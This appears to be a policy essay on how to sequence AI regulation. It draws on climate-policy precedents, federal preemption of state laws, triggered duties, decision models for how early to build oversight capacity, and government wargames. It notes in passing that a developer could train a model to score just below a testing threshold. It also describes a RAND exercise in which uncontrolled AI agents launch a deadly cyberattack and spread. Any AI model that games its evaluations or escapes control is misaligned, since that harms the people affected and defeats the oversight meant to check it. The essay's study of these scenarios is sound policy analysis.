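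Even a successful first reform may leave the harder one still to be passed. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, by Huilin Luo, Wei Peng and colleagues, used a model of the American energy system to compare subsidies followed by penalties with penalties from the start. Starting with subsidies still required penalties of a similar size to reach the same long-term emissions. In *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, Clark describes some scenarios in which the penalties began after 10 or 20 years. The model could calculate the penalties' effects but not whether a legislature would pass them.

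#### Policies that protect themselves

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, argue that governments should deliberately create path dependence. Their example is a smoker trying to quit, who might pay a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she expects to want them most. They ask whether a policy is immediately hard to reverse, whether support for it will grow, and whether it will spread to people it does not yet cover. They think sweeping reforms usually fail to win enough support, or cause such a shock that people do not comply.

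One of their examples is voluntary registers of greenhouse-gas emissions, which environmental groups supported as a step towards compulsory reporting and companies joined so that later rules would reward them for acting early. Regulated companies may also want their competitors to face the same rules, which gives the coalition a reason to keep growing.

But a policy can meet all three tests and still block a better one, as happened with American health insurance. A tax exemption for prepaid hospital plans in the 1930s helped Blue Cross plans grow from 600,000 members in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945, and universal public coverage became harder to achieve. Levin and colleagues therefore advise against first steps that lock in low standards or give early beneficiaries a reason to keep others out.

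Recent American climate policy also suggests that a coalition may not be enough. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave clean-energy companies large subsidies, but Congress cut many of them in July 2025. Three years of subsidies did not protect the law from a change of government, although Congress might have cut more without the coalition. Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, still considers this strategy the most promising way to build lasting support for cutting emissions.

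#### How much of this applies to AI?

Subsidies for solar power created an industry that competed with coal. AI auditors would instead depend on developers for their income and might lose business if development slowed, so AI safety rules are likely to build a weaker coalition than clean-energy subsidies did. The argument about competitors applies better to AI, because a developer that already pays for testing has a reason to want its rivals to pay too.

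Solar panels all do much the same job, and they became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. AI audits may not become cheaper in the same way. Auditors will also learn, but each new generation of models may need more difficult tests.

Time is an even bigger difference. In the groups of countries Linsenmeier and colleagues studied, the average gap between adopting other climate policies and adopting a carbon price ranged from about five to 18 years. Governments preparing for advanced AI may not have that long. But the countries that adopted carbon pricing most recently had adopted fewer other climate policies first, after controlling for differences such as income. This could be because they learned from others or because clean technology had become cheaper. If learning was the reason, governments that regulate AI later may also be able to skip some steps.

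### When a mild measure lowers support for a stronger one

In 2019, three behavioural researchers published six experiments on whether a mild policy reduces support for a strict one. They asked participants to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax, usually of $40 per ton. The mild alternative was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out.

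In the first experiment, some participants could either adopt the tax or do nothing. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax fell from 70% to 55% when the nudge was available, even though choosing the nudge did not rule out the tax. In some later experiments, participants decided on one policy before they saw the other.

| Participants in the experiment | Support for the carbon tax alone or before the nudge | Support with the nudge available or already considered |
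|---|---|---|
| 201 online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online, standard description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| 800 online, description stressing its costs | 46% | 38% |
| 802 online | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 online | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 757 online | 70% | 60% |

The two rows for 800 participants come from the same experiment, and the table leaves out groups from some of the other experiments. The two drops in the 800-person experiment and the drop in the last row were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Across the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small but clearly above zero.

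The experiment with 802 participants helps explain the result. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a cheaper way to deal with the same problem. They were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies, because an unrelated nudge, which enrolled workers in a pension plan, left support for the carbon tax at 44%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge.

Policy experience did not prevent this effect. More than half of the policy graduates said they had influenced public policy in their work, yet support for the tax fell by 17 percentage points among the graduates as a whole. In the last experiment, however, support for the tax recovered to 72% when participants read that the nudge would have little effect, and support for the nudge itself barely changed.

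These experiments measured immediate reactions to hypothetical choices. Companies had no time to grow, hire lobbyists or get used to the rules, so the experiments could not detect the benefits that Meckling and colleagues expect. The climate histories cover many years, but they cannot show whether carbon pricing would have arrived sooner without the subsidies. A mild policy could therefore reduce demand for a stronger one at first and still build support for it later.

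The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the nudge because it addresses the same danger as a law on audits, at much less cost to the companies. The effect on voters may be smaller than it was for the carbon tax, which would have raised their own bills, but legislators under pressure from AI companies may find the accord a more tempting substitute. The last experiment suggests that supporters of a mild AI law should say plainly what it leaves undone, such as giving the government power to stop a release.

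### Four versions of preemption

A federal AI law that is only a first step nationally could prevent states from going further, depending on how far it overrides state law. Proposals since 2025 have differed a great deal on this.

#### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The moratorium would not have replaced the laws it blocked with federal safety duties. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, while the Senate version made the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money.

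The House's approach would have made stronger reform harder. State officials could not have gained experience enforcing AI safety laws, Congress would have had no state results to learn from, and companies would have spent a decade building their businesses around the absence of rules. However, a national law might have been somewhat easier to write, because it would not have had to fit around existing state laws.

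More senators voted to remove the moratorium than opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned it shortly before the vote, and Cruz then joined almost every other senator in voting to remove the moratorium. Still, the defeat made it harder to ask states to give up their laws for nothing. By 2026, the leading proposals in Congress offered federal rules in exchange.

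#### The executive order

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked for a proposal for a national law.

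The order did not stop large states from acting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July. The order may have had more influence on smaller states that could not easily afford a lawsuit or the loss of federal money, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Even if a later president disbanded the task force, a state that had held back would still have to write and pass its law.

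#### The three-year clause

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 would have preempted only state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, not their use. Roll Call reports that the clause would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on labelling AI-generated content. The draft would also have replaced the three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce.

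This would have made it easier for companies to follow one set of rules and for federal officials to collect comparable reports, but harder for states to respond to new dangers in how companies build models. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the existing minimum into a federal maximum.

The three-year limit would have given states their powers back unless Congress acted. Companies that wanted to keep preemption would then have needed a new law, and safety advocates could have demanded stronger duties in return. But Congress often extends temporary measures. In 1998, it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

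#### A federal minimum

A milder kind of preemption removes only state rules that contradict federal law. Blackburn proposed this in a March 2026 draft, as the legal news site Mondaq explains. The revised FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act, both from November, would protect states further by explicitly allowing stricter state laws.

A federal minimum would let states keep testing ideas that Congress had rejected. Illinois could keep its audits, for example, and Congress could adopt them later if they worked. State rules can also change what companies want from Congress. Meckling and Trachtman (2024) argue in *The home state effect* that climate policies in a company's home state can shape its position on national policy. A company that has already paid to follow a state rule loses less from a similar federal one. But in their evidence on electricity utilities, the states' underlying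 politics seemed to explain the companies' positions better than the costs they had already absorbed did.

Car emissions provide a clearer example. The Clean Air Act generally reserves standards for new cars to the federal government, but it lets California seek permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. In 2009, carmakers that had been fighting California's greenhouse-gas limits in court accepted a national standard of similar strictness, partly to avoid two sets of rules. If California had not been able to go first, they would have had less reason to agree. But this arrangement is not secure, since Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's permissions in 2025.

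A federal minimum is better for later reform than a maximum, but it is harder to pass because it gives companies less in return. Companies' complaint about conflicting rules has some merit. A developer can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline by reporting within 72 hours, but two states could require incompatible methods of auditing the same model. Congress could override rules that conflict in this way and still let states set stricter requirements.

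### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

The three-year clause shows how much depends on what happens when legislators do nothing. Whoever drafts a partial reform can choose that default in advance.

| Feature | What happens if legislators do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | Opponents only have to block its renewal |
| Scheduled review | The rule usually stays the same | Legislators can ignore the findings |
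| Minimum standard | States can keep or add stricter rules | A low minimum may start to look sufficient |
| Triggered duty | A stricter duty begins when a stated condition is met | Someone has to decide whether the condition has been met |

#### Expiry dates

Pahle and colleagues suggest expiry dates for subsidies that a technology should eventually stop needing. For AI, an expiry date can also force Congress to reconsider a rule before it goes badly out of date. The National Security Agency had used a section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That section expired in June 2015, and the next day Congress and President Obama enacted a replacement that ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, supporters of the programme could have refused to hold a vote.

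Opponents can use the same deadline to end a law they could not have repealed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Opponents normally need 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president to repeal a permanent law, but only 41 senators or control of the House schedule to stop the renewal of an expiring one.

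Opponents of renewing a law may not object to the law itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress later revived it temporarily. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal stalled partly because of objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a separate part of the government's cyber defences. The June 2026 AI draft would have extended the law through 2035.

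It therefore matters which part of an AI law expires first. If preemption ends after three years but the federal safety duties continue, companies have to return to Congress and bargain. If the duties end but preemption continues, companies can wait, and neither level of government will have rules in force. A bill that trades preemption for safety duties should at least make them expire at the same time.

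#### Reviews that take effect

A scheduled review is safer for a law's supporters because the law stays in force if Congress ignores the findings, but this also means the review may change nothing. California's annual review of its definitions has this problem because officials can only recommend amendments.

Congress used a stronger form of review to close military bases in the 1990s. An independent commission proposed a list of closures, and if the president approved it, the list took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole. Members of Congress could not save a base in their own district by quietly delaying a vote. An AI law could handle proposed changes to testing standards the same way. Legislators might reasonably refuse to let a commission add major new duties this way, because voters could not easily hold anyone responsible.

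#### Duties with a trigger

Switzerland has used a triggered duty in climate policy. Its levy on heating fuels began at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2008, and later versions of the law raised it automatically when the country missed its emissions targets. By 2018 it had reached 96 francs. In June 2021, voters narrowly rejected a law that would have allowed a levy of up to 210 francs. The existing levy still rose to 120 francs the following January, because the country had missed its 2020 target. It stopped there because the old law allowed no higher levy.

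An AI law could similarly start with reporting, then require government approval for release once a model showed a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Legislators who doubt that models will become so dangerous might accept the approval requirement because they expect it never to apply. Companies would also know in advance what could trigger it.

However, emissions are much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities. A developer could leave out the tests most likely to trigger the duty or train its model to score just below the limit. Officials might also hesitate to declare that the condition had been met if doing so would delay a popular product. Testing therefore has to be in place before the trigger is needed. Winter and Bullock would build testing capacity now and leave most restrictions for later, since building it would use public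 money in the short term rather than slow innovation.

The law could also make the stricter duty begin on a fixed date unless an agency had tested the leading models and certified that they remained below the limit. A staff shortage at the agency would then delay the exemption, whereas it would delay the safeguard if the duty began only after the agency found that models had become dangerous. Companies would therefore have a reason to support the agency's budget.

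## Choosing when the timing of advanced AI is unknown

A triggered duty works only if testers are already in place, and nobody knows when the trigger will come. Officials therefore have to choose how early to build strong powers over AI, such as the power to stop a release.

A simple model shows how much lead time matters. Suppose the need for these powers arrives at a constant yearly rate, r. At r = 0.1, it arrives after ten years on average, and a year without it doesn't change the risk in the next. The chance that the need doesn't arrive within one year is e^(−r), so the chance that it doesn't arrive within L years is e^(−rL). If a government starts building today with a lead time of L years, the chance that the need arrives before it is ready is 1 − e^(−rL).

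With a lead time of three years, that chance is about 26% at r = 0.1 and 59% at r = 0.3. Cutting the lead time to one year would lower the figures to 10% and 26%.

### Waiting, preparing and acting now

To compare the options, we also assume a loss of 100 from being unready, 30 from premature rules and 5 from preparing, over a planning period of ten years. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

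A government that waits starts building only when the need arrives, so it suffers the loss if that happens at any point in the ten years. A government that prepares will hire testers, build secure laboratories and draft legislation now. It pays 5 and remains exposed for three years. A government that acts now does all this and also imposes strict rules. These could include a flat ban on training AI models above a certain size, which takes less expert judgement than licensing them one by one. The model assumes, in favour of acting now, that the strict rules remove the danger from the first day, so this option always costs 35.

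| Yearly rate r | Average time until the need arrives | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of preparing | Expected cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 years | **4.9** | 6.5 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 63.2 | **30.9** | 35 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 95.0 | 64.3 | **35** |

Waiting is best when r is below about 0.0075, meaning the need has less than an even chance of arriving within about 92 years. Acting now is best when r is above about 0.12, meaning the need has more than an even chance of arriving within about six years. Preparing is best between these values. An official who gives even odds of the need arriving within ten years and a colleague who gives even odds of it arriving within 40 should therefore both prepare.

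The best policy depends as much on the benefits lost to strict rules as on when advanced AI arrives. If strict rules sacrifice benefits worth only 10, acting now is already the best choice at r = 0.035, but if they sacrifice benefits worth 60, it is best only when r is above 0.31. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about policy because one expects strict rules to sacrifice more of AI's benefits.

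Long preparation is also little use against an immediate danger. At r = 1, there is a 95% chance that the need arises within three years, and preparing saves slightly less than it costs. At that rate, a government would have to shorten the lead time or act at once.

Economists have studied similar delays in capital investment. In *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014) count capacity under construction together with capacity already in use. They find that this total should never fall below the best forecast of future demand, minus one allowance for paying upfront and another for uncertainty. By the same logic, a testing office should hire for the models it expects to exist when its recruits have their clearances, which may be quite different from today's.

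### When waiting destroys options

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has option value if useful information will arrive while the government can still act on it.

Suppose the rate r is either 0.02 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the government has to choose today. Acting now costs 35, slightly less than the average of 37.6 for preparing. But if a year of research would reveal the true rate, the government could prepare in the meantime and impose strict rules only if the rate turned out to be high, which would lower the average cost to 32. If the research took two years, only one year of exposure would remain, too little to make acting on the result worthwhile, so acting now would again be best.

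*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that waiting can be the best climate policy when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

The result changes if the government can easily lift its rules. Suppose strict rules cost 3 a year and the government drops them as soon as research shows that the rate is low. Acting first and relaxing later then costs 23.5 on average, less than any of the other plans. Much of the argument for holding back therefore depends on premature rules being hard to remove. That worry is reasonable for a statute, whose repeal 41 senators can block, but weaker for an executive order.

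AI itself can also be hard to withdraw. The economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms, such as job losses, are difficult to assess until people use AI in real markets, so slowing its adoption would also slow learning. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, explains that learning through use works only if society can reverse the adoption. If developers have published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy.

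Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the dangers over time. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when progress is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, favour learning, but they differ from him on how much AI to release in the meantime. The right amount depends on whether bad rules or bad deployments are harder to undo, and economic theory alone is not enough to determine which.

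Waiting also does not build the ability to act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, compares waiting with running a pilot. Both leave the company free to decide later, but only the pilot teaches its staff how to use the technology. The study also cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that a delayed decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, can limit losses in the meantime and will face a meaningful choice.

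A government without staff or legal powers fails the first of these conditions. It loses options by waiting whenever preparation takes longer than the warning it will get. For example, if it needs three years to prepare for a danger and waits for a warning that comes two years ahead, it will not be ready in time. This is why Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity early.

### How preparation can go wrong

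The table assumes that preparation always works. If it had only a 50% chance of working, its expected cost at r = 0.1 would rise from 30.9 to 49.6, which is still less than the cost of waiting. Hiring delays could stretch a three-year programme to five years, which would raise the chance of being unready from 26% to 39%.

Officials can misuse powers that their predecessors created for emergencies. A unit able to shut down a dangerous model within hours could also shut down the model of a company that had criticised the president. This risk is plausible, since a federal judge found in 2026 that the government's measures against Anthropic were probably retaliation. The table leaves out the harm from misuse, which grows with the strength of the powers. Court review and published criteria would reduce that harm, though they might also slow a response.

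Assuming a constant rate is another simplification. The danger probably grows as models improve, so a year of delay may do more harm later than it would today. Government policy can also change the rate. A testing office that made companies more confident about releasing powerful models could make the need arise sooner.

Political feasibility can reverse the ranking. At r = 0.3, acting now with strict rules leads to a loss of 35, and preparing leads to a loss of 64.3. But if a failed attempt to pass strict rules left the government with nothing, at a loss of 95, those rules would need at least a 51% chance of passing to be a better choice than preparation. If supporters could fall back on preparation after a defeat, they would lose much less by trying. A legislator's choice therefore depends largely on whether proposing strict rules puts the milder ones at risk.

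### Plans that hold up across many futures

The model needs a value for r, and people disagree widely about it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans based on a single forecast tend to lead to gridlock, because nobody accepts the assumptions, or to overconfidence.

In *robust decision making*, analysts test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures instead of choosing one forecast. They then use *scenario discovery*, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes as finding the combinations of inputs for which a plan underperforms the alternatives. No single run has to be accurate because, as *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains, the value comes from comparing many runs to learn when strategies succeed or fail.

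A small version can combine the three values of r in the table with three possible costs of strict rules (10, 30 and 60) to make nine futures. In each future, a plan's *regret* is its cost minus the cost of the best of the three original options.

| Plan | Largest regret | Future in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | r = 0.3, strict rules cost 10 |
| Prepare | 49 | r = 0.3, strict rules cost 10 |
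| Act now | 60 | r = 0.005, strict rules cost 60 |
| Prepare, then reconsider after a year | 23 | r = 0.3, strict rules cost 10 |

The fourth plan assumes that the government receives a reliable signal after a year showing which future it is in, then imposes strict rules if they are worth their cost. Preparing does worst when strict rules are needed soon and cost little, and the signal cuts the regret in that case by more than half.

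Producing this table required agreement on the list of futures, though not on their probabilities. Without the three futures in which strict rules cost 60, the largest regret from acting now would fall to 30, and acting now would look better than simply preparing. An analyst could therefore get a preferred answer by choosing which futures to include.

Frelinger and Mueller apply similar thinking to AI without a formal model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep leaders' long-term options open.

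#### Deciding in advance when to change course

*Adaptive policy pathways* add a timetable. Planners map out several sequences of measures, work out when each measure would stop being enough, and choose indicators, called *signposts*, for when to switch. They must also decide early enough to leave time to put the next measure in place.

The Environment Agency plans London's flood defences this way. It monitors sea level and other conditions while it decides whether to improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one. Because a new barrier would take decades, the agency intends to choose by 2040 so that the upgraded defences can be working by 2070.

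An AI pathway might start with voluntary testing, move to compulsory audits if a developer refused access, and then to licensing if models became good enough at breaking into computer networks. Officials should also specify what evidence would justify relaxing the rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials want licensing in force by the time models succeed in 80% of test attacks on well-defended networks, and that licensing takes two years to set up.

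Suppose models succeed in 20% of attacks in a test in January 2028 and 35% in January 2029. At that pace they will reach 80% in January 2032. If a reform must be in place by then and takes two years, officials have until January 2030 to decide. But if progress doubles to 30 percentage points a year after the second test, models will reach 80% in July 2030, and officials should have decided by July 2028, six months before the second result. If they had already hired the staff and drafted the law, and needed only six months to finish, they could still decide in January 2030.

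A signpost is useful only if it gives enough warning. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, points out that when everyone involved keeps information secret, a signpost may not appear until a response is already needed. Governments would then have to prepare for many dangers that never occur. The proposal's author knew of nobody using these computational methods for AI governance.

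False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. A sensible first response to an alarm would therefore be another test or a short delay, followed by stricter measures if the result held up.

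Signposts also need continued monitoring. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that adaptive policy depends on continuously updated information about AI's abilities and effects. Mengesha expects monitoring without steady funding to dwindle to occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

Leading developers already have triggers in their safety policies, but these mostly govern each company's own decisions. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to the same set of scenarios. The authority running the registry could then spot gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a data centre.

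Companies could make promises they did not intend to keep, so the proposal includes bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. They have reasons to resist the proposal, because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. But the registry could also reassure them. In climate experiments that Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Seeing what others had committed to might make each company more willing to pay for its own precautions.

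### What happens when people rehearse

Computer simulations can't show what information people will ask for in a crisis or what they will argue about. Researchers have used games and workshops to study this.

#### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies in a race to build advanced AI. In the tabletop version, two teams play states and two play companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a preset technology tree, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together.

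*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements led a structured discussion with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had observed. The facilitators reported that players mostly overlooked how their early policy choices shaped later ones. They also reported that races destabilised the simulated world and that unexpected crises sharply altered the course of AI.

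The finding about early choices fits Pierson's argument that politicians have little reason to look far ahead. But players did not face re-election, so something else must explain their behaviour. They had only two policy actions a turn, so they may have concentrated on the most urgent problem. The evidence comes from facilitators' recollections rather than a systematic count of players' decisions, and the paper's first three authors helped develop the game.

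#### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises about AGI. In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 players act as senior national security officials advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss an initial report, then receive an update in which the crisis has usually worsened. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

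*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world.

Players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They regarded the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. Doing both would be very hard, so they put a high value on finding the source quickly. Some measures made sense in either case, including stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and plans to disable dangerous machines. Planners call these *no-regret* actions, although they still cost money that a government could spend elsewhere.

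Players also wanted things that nobody could create during the crisis, such as secure communications, backup systems and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. Smith and colleagues think US policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through legislation passed in advance. If so, the options officials have in a crisis will depend on what was prepared beforehand.

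Another scenario, Two Moonshots, tested how players responded to a deadline. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players' recommendations over six runs depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This suggests another danger of long lead times, which is that officials who cannot get powers quickly through normal channels may try to act without the safeguards.

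#### Workshops in Ottawa and Washington

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, organised the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out five paths for AI up to 2030, from a stall to exponential progress. They combined these with different assumptions about how well people could control AI and how many developers were in the lead.

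The five scenarios ranged from AI that barely improved to a superintelligence that nobody could control. If AI stalled, the main tasks would be to encourage its use and strengthen cyber defences. Countries would have to cooperate to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence. The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the whole range, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

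The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the number of alarming scenarios is not evidence of how likely they are. The exercise gives reasons to consider a high value of r but no way to estimate r.

The Federation of American Scientists held a forum for about 80 people in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement that uncertainty about timing strengthened the case for early planning. Participants wanted no-regret measures such as independent government testing, better information-sharing with developers and contingency plans. The federation also proposed signposts, including AI's ability to automate research and to work independently for long periods.

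These signposts need numerical thresholds. Without one for automated research, one official could say that AI has passed the first signpost because it writes much of the code at some developers, while another could say that it hasn't because people still direct the research. If a government had tied a stronger measure to that signpost, the two would now disagree about whether to use it.

#### From players to real officials

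The exercises in Britain, Canada and the United States all point towards more testing, monitoring and planning, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Organisers invited people with an interest in AI or national security and often asked them directly how to prepare. RAND's exercises assume that a crisis has happened, which makes preparation look valuable. None of these projects tested whether players would give up another programme to pay for preparation.

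The players also differed from the people who would make the decisions. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom were in the same session. Four runs with such different groups can reveal problems planners have missed, but not how often a real president's advisers would choose a particular response. Real advisers would also face legal objections, rival agencies, news coverage and the possibility of getting people killed.

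Smith and colleagues plan a better comparison, repeating the scenario with some players able to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups reached agreement sooner or avoided harmful responses, RAND would have some evidence of what faster analysis could achieve. Assigning groups at random would make the evidence stronger. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends another method, which is to write a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. Many proposals run into trouble at this stage, when faults are much easier to fix than in a crisis.

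Even a good exercise cannot show that officials will act on what they learn. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan in place before any attack, but there is still no public sign that the Pentagon's AI futures committee has met.

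## The main reform programmes and the case for each

Some people who plan for advanced AI want governments mostly to leave its development alone. Others want governments to hire the staff and collect the information that strict rules would require, but not to impose those rules yet. A third group wants to change who controls the technology, either by giving officials the power to stop companies from developing it or by taking the work away from companies.

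### Continuation and slow adaptation

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for *permissionless innovation*, in which developers can build and release AI without asking anyone first. In Winter and Bullock's account of this view, the government would only enforce existing laws and help companies agree on voluntary standards. The case for it is that regulators have often done more harm than good when a technology was new.

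Nuclear power is a common example. Winter and Bullock reject Thierer's conclusion but take the history seriously. They write that regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, and that air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The Trump administration's case is partly about competition with other countries. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that too many restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American companies while China catches up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration objects more to general, binding duties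 than to intervention itself. In July 2025 he said that the country wanted rules but "they have to be smart", and in June 2026 his officials restricted two companies' models.

Continuation is the easiest programme to adopt because it requires no new legislation. Winter and Bullock doubt that it can last. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect the government to step in similarly if a general-purpose AI system gains comparable military importance. They think people who favour leaving AI to the market usually assume, without saying so, that it will never become that powerful. CNAS draws a different lesson from nuclear history than Thierer does. It argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades, so a government that wants AI to flourish should try to prevent an equivalent disaster.

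A supporter of permissionless innovation could reply that governments controlled nuclear weapons after they knew what the weapons were. Winter and Bullock concede that detailed rules written before anyone was developing the bomb would probably have been foolish. This argument works if officials still have time to act once the danger is clear, which depends on how long they need to prepare.

#### AI as a normal technology

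In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different argument for gradual adaptation. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. If AI spreads as slowly, governments can usually deal with harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over keeping powerful models from most people.

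But attackers don't have to wait for society to reorganise. A hospital may need years to change how its doctors work with AI, while a criminal can attack the hospital's computers with a new model on the day it comes out. Slow adoption could therefore delay the benefits more than the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the hospital should use AI to find its own weaknesses, and that restricting one model helps only until somebody publishes another as good. This works if hospitals can move quickly, but their argument starts from the observation that organisations usually can't.

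In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort views of AI by whether people take its power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues note that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People with the opposite view, who take the obstacles seriously but not AI's power, treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

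Kapoor and colleagues reject both positions. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon may forget that clinical trials take years, while a sceptic may treat the trials as a fixed limit. Kapoor and colleagues would ask which parts of drug testing could safely be faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

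They place little weight on controlling the most capable models, but they want major reform of the institutions that use AI or have to cope with it. A government could follow their advice by overhauling its drug regulator while leaving AI law almost untouched.

They also take *recursive self-improvement* seriously, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They expect it to be harder than many forecasters do, because AI has advanced faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The tests covered only particular models and a particular kind of research, and they plan to repeat them as models improve. If agents start to pass, part of the case for gradual adaptation will weaken.

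### Building capacity before committing to rules

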